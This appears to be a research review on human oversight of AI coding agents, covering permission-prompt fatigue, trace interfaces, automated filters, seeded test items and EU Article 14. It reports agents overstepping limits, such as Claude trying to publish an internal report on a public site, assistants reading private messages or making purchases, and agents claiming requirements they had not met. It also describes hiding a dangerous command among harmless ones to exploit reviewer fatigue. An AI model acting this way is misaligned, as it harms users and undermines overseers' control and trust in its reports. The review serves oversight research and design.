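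Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan is written in ordinary language, and users can reject one for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another way of organising the code. Users also see far fewer plans than permission prompts, and nobody knows how carefully they would read their fiftieth plan of the day.

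The 97% also leaves out every command that users have chosen not to review. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Zhong and colleagues point out that without such settings, users can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

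Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

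This comparison is observational, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who work on live systems may prefer to approve each command by hand. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual approval were safer. The monitoring could also distort the figures if it flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command, because those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage even if it had caused no less harm overall.

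### What an approval tells you

Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

The interviews give some idea of why. One practitioner found it exhausting to read and decide on every request. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work and didn't read anything.

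Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a deadline and shouldn't count as a stable preference. Suppose someone hurrying to finish a job approves ten file uploads in a row. A tool that learns from past approvals might let the eleventh go ahead without asking, although the person never decided that uploads were fine.

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated check had missed. The check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent, sometimes the user's approval of a similar action. So carelessly approving one action can also lead the automated check to allow a similar one.

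The study has the usual limits of self-reports, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online communities. Still, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a survey of 203 developers. The survey covered seven kinds of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review.

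Even among developers who check the agent's code carefully, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The careful reviewers may see the code as their responsibility and the permission prompts as an interruption. But the developers who inspected the exact changes to the code approved four of the riskier kinds of action less freely.

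Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless, so something the survey didn't measure probably explains the gap. In any case, warning people about past incidents doesn't look like a promising remedy.

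### Would fewer prompts help?

If fatigue is the main problem, agents should ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes this argument with a simulation. No people took part in it, and Turan assumed how quickly a reviewer tires instead of measuring it. At the ℓth review, the simulated reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

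where C is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan combined this formula with a language model's risk scores for 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With C at 25, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about only the riskiest 64% and automatically allowing the rest let 42% through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one dangerous command behind a stream of harmless requests. In a system that asks about most routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the attacker a 40% chance of success.

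These results follow almost directly from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. They show only that extra prompts could make a system less safe. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. If real users are like those testers, asking them less often would help them catch only a few more dangerous commands.

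Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were dangerous. People may well disagree this much too, but we can't tell that from three characters played by one model.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested fewer permission prompts on people. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went further, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

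One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
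|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustments, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided every time (95% CI 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

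The rules were weak mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

It is harder to explain why these people approved so much more when asked. Some of the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because actions stopped by a "never" rule count as blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, and the three designs differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

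Yan added more people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which could have skewed the comparison. The result was similar among participants from the randomised stage alone, but only 16 of them had written rules.

Both groups with fewer prompts blocked less overreach than the group that faced all 18. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people more careful. It doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day, since even the people who decided on all 18 prompts spent less than two and a half minutes doing so.

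The second group's results also show that human review can fail after automated review succeeds. The model correctly passed all seven overreach actions to the person, who approved nearly half of them. Similarly, when Claude Code's automated check blocks a command, Claude sometimes asks the user for approval, and a user who approves without thinking undoes the block.

Approving overreach was not always an error. Everyone in the rules group who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many real travellers would welcome that help. Participants also had no real money or private data at stake. But some approvals contradicted answers that participants had given before the simulated day, when they were asked about some of the same actions. The people who wrote rules were later asked about 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take,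 and they approved 24. This is another reason to doubt that an approval reflects a settled preference.

### Reading what the agent did

If people approve harmful actions because they don't understand them, more information should help. Many agent systems provide a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, often with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The last two studies used finished tasks, so they tested whether people can spot an agent's errors, not whether they would have refused an action in time.

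In the first study, participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only half of the participants in those attempts noticed.

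The second study compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, which could explain why the flowchart did worst.

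For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this linked design and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the linked design and 271 with the original trace. In a study this small, that difference could be due to chance.

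Accuracy rose from 73% with the original trace to 77% with the new one because people rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. Judging from the reported averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, but rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new one.

The new design also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.6 with the original trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this increase. They had marked the requirements by hand but relied on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

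This may be why Hossain and colleagues found no such problem. In their study, confidence matched accuracy slightly better among people who saw consequence statements than among people who saw a plain log of the same facts. The statements came from correct records and left the judgment to the reader, whereas a green tick is itself a judgment and may be wrong.

People are often highly confident in bad work even without ticks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

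Both skill and effort seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, and typed for a smaller share of that time, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a misleading way to measure careful oversight.

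In two other tasks, the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. This may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, a user who has just caught a dangerous command may relax after a few harmless prompts.

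## What should an oversight interface optimize?

Developers can judge an oversight interface by how fast reviewers work, how often they agree with each other, or how much they like using it. These are all easy to measure, but they can all improve while reviewers catch fewer harmful actions.

### Speed, agreement and satisfaction

Approving a permission prompt by reflex is faster than reading it, so a fall in review time may mean worse oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign of waning attention. Output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that business customers who use Claude Code's auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. That may be a real benefit, but the figure would include any harmful changes too.

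Agreement can rise for the wrong reason too. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same dangerous command, and each has a probability r of refusing it. They agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

If r is 17%, as it was for Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, they agree 72% of the time, nearly always because both approve. If r falls to 5%, as it did when the testers were tired, they agree about 90% of the time. Some statistics correct for chance agreement, but they don't correct for shared misconceptions. For example, three reviewers who don't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure will all agree on the wrong answer.

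Satisfaction is harder to dismiss, because people may stop using a tool they hate. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance on AI. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ranked the agent's full trace last for preference and first for helping them check its work. Preference isn't always a bad guide, though, since the participants' favourite design, the list of requirements and assumptions, was also the summary with which they caught the most errors.

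People can also be satisfied with an answer because they can't see what is missing from it. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes Glassman's Google search about how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. The AI-generated answer gave rates between 5% and 7% for women over 35, named a source and fitted what she expected. The source page showed that the figures covered only assisted reproduction, and it gave an even higher rate for younger women, which the answer left out. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* notes that design guidelines often recommend easy ways to dismiss or change an AI's choices, but that people have to notice a bad choice before they can use these options.

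These measures become more dangerous if developers train on them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, developers count the approvals as successes, and training makes later plans more confidently worded and even easier to skim. They don't show that this has happened.

### Adding up the costs

A better goal is the least expected harm for a given amount of human attention. As a sum:

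expected cost = (missed harms × cost of each) + (false alarms × cost of each) + (reviewing time × cost per hour)

This sum should count slowness as one disadvantage to weigh against the others. It leaves out agreement and satisfaction, which matter only if they change one of its terms.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. A missed danger costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $5, and an hour of reviewing costs $60. Each prompt takes six seconds to review. An automated filter flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. A fresh reviewer refuses 17% of the dangerous actions they see and a tired one refuses 5%, while both refuse 1% of the harmless ones. The rates for the filter and for dangerous actions come from Anthropic's tests, and the other numbers are invented.

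| Design | Dangerous actions stopped | False alarms | Reviewing time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tired reviewer sees everything | 5 | 99 | 17 hours | $96,500 |
| A fresh reviewer sees what the filter flags | 15 | Under 1 | 13 minutes | $85,000 |
| The filter blocks what it flags | 89 | 40 | None | $11,200 |

Sending only the flagged actions to a fresh reviewer stops about 15% of the dangerous ones (0.89 × 0.17). That is three times as many as the tired reviewer stops, in a small fraction of the time. But letting the filter block the flagged actions directly stops 89%.

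The 17% is probably too pessimistic here, because Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command each, whereas more than two thirds of the flagged actions are dangerous. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers refused about 76% of those when the prompt stated the consequence. At that rate the reviewer would stop 67% of the dangerous actions, still fewer than the filter would stop alone. A reviewer who only confirms or overrules the filter's blocks can't catch anything the filter missed. They can allow harmless actions that it blocked, but in this example that would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were more than half as bad as a missed danger.

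Asking the tired reviewer to check everything the filter let through doesn't help much either. The reviewer would stop an average of about 0.5 dangerous actions, saving $550 but costing nearly $1,000 in time and $500 in extra false alarms. The check would save money overall only if a missed danger cost more than about $2,700. The best design therefore depends on how much a missed danger would cost, so a single interface for every action is unlikely to be right.

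### What the person is still needed for

The user has information that the filter doesn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the filter may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if Claude lacks context about its surroundings. For example, deleting a folder might be routine tidying or might destroy the only copy of someone's results.

In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A filter blocked this and prompted the user to choose what to do next. This is a useful division of work, because a filter can detect that a public site is the wrong place for an internal report, but the user has to decide where the report should go.

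People can also set limits beforehand. Claude Code has a category of actions that the filter is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and users can add their own rules to that category. To go ahead with such an action, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, both of which are much harder to do by accident than pressing Enter.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Such review can save far more than it costs. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions change live systems, and two of these are dangerous ones that the filter missed, each of which would cost $20,000. Spending five minutes on each of the 50 costs $250, and catching just one of the two saves $20,000.

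### Separating slips from other misses

A missed harm counts the same in the sum whatever its cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to reduce misses. Undo logs, repeated items and seeded items each give partial evidence about the cause.

An undo log records the answers that people take back, so it can't count slips that nobody notices. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked people searching for faint letters to confirm each answer, and let them return to the image if they had made an error. The participants changed 2.8% of their answers. Some of those changes corrected slips and others were second thoughts, so a log should also record how long each reversal took. It should also record which answer replaced which, since people may slip far more often when the right answer is the unusual one.

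Repeated items can catch some of those. If the share of repeated pairs with conflicting answers is d, solving d = 2ε(1 − ε) for the slip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If 20 of 1,000 pairs conflict, the conflict rate d is 2% and the estimated slip rate ε is about 1%, though with chance variation alone ε could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. The estimate will be too high if reviewers change their minds between judgments, and too low if a confusing layout causes the same slip both times. Developers should also calculate ε separately for harmful and harmless items.

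Seeded items show how many known harms people miss altogether. Combined with the other methods, they can also give some idea of why. Suppose reviewers see 200 plainly dangerous seeded commands and approve 60. They take back 15 of those approvals within a few seconds, so those were probably slips. At the end of the session, the developer shows them the other 45 commands and asks what each would do. They can't explain the danger in 10, so those approvals were probably mistakes. They see the danger in the remaining 35 immediately.

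Those 35 could be unnoticed slips or commands that nobody read. The time before each approval helps distinguish the two, because nobody can read a long command in half a second. The developer might then find that an undo key would fix 15 of the misses, clearer prompts would help with 10, and most of the rest came from people who had stopped reading.

Developers must keep the seeded items out of the training data and the measured failure rate. Otherwise, planting 200 dangerous commands among 10,000 real ones would make an agent look much more dangerous than it is.

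### Does seeding help people catch real targets?

Airports already seed their X-ray screening with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to the scans of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training. The system is mainly meant to train and monitor staff, but seeding might also improve the search itself by making targets less rare.

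Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the real displays, and students got no feedback on those. Some students also saw 50 seeded displays scattered among 250 real ones. Each seeded display contained a T, which the program circled after the student answered. Other students saw a block of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of which contained a T.

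Both groups found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them. False alarms, where they reported a T that wasn't there, stayed below 2.2% in every condition. With the extra displays, people took about a quarter of a second longer to answer "absent". They also had to search 20% more displays and spend three seconds on feedback for each extra one.

When people had to look for both Ts and Os, seeding helped more with whichever letter appeared more often among the seeds. Eye tracking suggested that the seeds drew people's attention towards similar shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Another experiment suggested that seeding works by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone does not explain the gain.

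Seeding prompts with harmful commands has a serious limitation for AI oversight. Seeding commands that delete files might help people notice deletions but do little to help them notice a leaked password. It would probably help least with a new kind of harm that nobody had thought to seed.

Chen and Howe asked whether seeding would be a better use of people's time than having a second person check everything. They imitated breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements. In the seeded version, only one person initially searched each real image, and the time saved went to seeded images. The seeds raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the seeds, as radiologists would have to.

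In the letter experiment, seeding seemed to increase both hits and false alarms. A second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Both rose again, while people's ability to tell targets from everything else stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also wasn't quite fair to double reading, because people in the letter experiment averaged 22.8 seconds on each "absent" answer with seeding and 13.5 seconds without it.

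Becker and colleagues compared seeding with no extra help, while Chen and Howe compared it with a second reader, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Seeding may be worth adding to a single reader's work without being better than adding a second reader.

More false alarms may be acceptable if missed harms are serious enough. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous, and seeding raises the share of dangerous actions that people catch by ten percentage points and the share of harmless actions they wrongly refuse by one. For every 1,000 actions, people then catch 0.1 more dangerous ones and refuse ten more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action is at least about 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, which is easily true of deleting a customer database but not of overwriting a draft.

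Seeding a permission prompt is also safe if only the text on the screen changes, as in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed seeds to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that employers could instead use the results to rate staff, and that measures tend to lose their value when people work towards them. Reviewers judged on seeded items have reason to learn what the seeds look like.

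Developers can also test their automated filters with planted attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that its filter had missed. After Anthropic improved the filter, Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Without these hidden attacks, nobody could have told whether the filter had improved in general or only on the attacks Apollo had shared.

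### Automate, redesign or change the job

Anthropic's answer is to automate routine checks and save people's attention for larger decisions. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People might then approve a plan, set its boundaries and leave individual commands to software.

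A harmless plan can lead to a harmful action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a plan to upload a report to an internal drive, for example, doesn't show that the agent will try a public site if the upload fails. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that agents make many of their assumptions at points nobody can predict during planning. Boundaries cover such cases only if someone has thought of them, and in Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who decided every time.

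The Singapore document also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That makes sense only if someone measures reliability independently of the approvals, because otherwise an agent whose harmful actions go unnoticed will appear reliable.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around the mental demands of oversight. They draw on the irony of automation, an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. This could happen with Claude Code, which may return to manual approval after the filter has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A user who has had little to review would then take over just as something seems to be going wrong.

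Mitchell and colleagues propose having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, similar to the re-entry checks in hospitals. The interface might also prompt reviewers to state what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could schedule breaks, regularly rotate staff into work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit personally from approving an output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, partly because breaks and rotations still work when a person's judgment is already poor.

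No trial shows how many more harmful actions people would catch with this combination, or how much time it would take. Some of the evidence for the underlying problem also comes from studies of tasks unlike agent supervision, including one of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes more broadly that most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably ask whether a better filter would prevent more harm for the same money.

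Mitchell and colleagues have a good reply: the harm from lost skill builds up over months, so a sum that covers one afternoon leaves it out. If automatic blocking gradually makes people worse at handling the cases that still reach them, the total should include those later misses. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in agent supervision, so the reply is a better argument for longer studies than for any particular redesign.

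In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a job someone has to do all day. They held workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. The groups then discussed what they needed and built paper models of better interfaces.

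Participants wanted to understand their responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and talk to other reviewers and the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on what makes work satisfying to produce twelve design considerations. This approach addresses problems that a clearer prompt can't, such as the time pressure on the practitioner who had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing.

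But people don't necessarily enjoy the checks that prevent the most harm. Some participants liked to concentrate on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade, regardless of whether the AI was likely to have graded them wrongly. Others looked for the AI's weak points or for borderline cases, which seems much more useful. Faas and colleagues studied what people need and did not test whether the paper designs would help anyone catch more errors. A designer who adopts them should therefore check that they reduce missed errors as well as make reviewers happier.

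Of these approaches, only automation has been tested on a large scale for how many dangerous commands it stops, so it is the best choice for routine commands today. Developers could try the other approaches on the decisions still left to people, and compare how many planted harms reviewers catch per hour with each.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets some requirements for oversight interfaces, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so many ordinary coding agents probably fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems with "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

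The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to ignore, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Summer Yue's struggle with OpenClaw shows why the safe state matters, since stopping an agent halfway through a deletion may not leave the system in one.

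For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

Under an amendment that the European Union adopted in 2026, Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

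Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate or maximum slip rate, and it doesn't mention seeded items. A provider could supply a stop button, an override and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether people notice the outputs they need to override.
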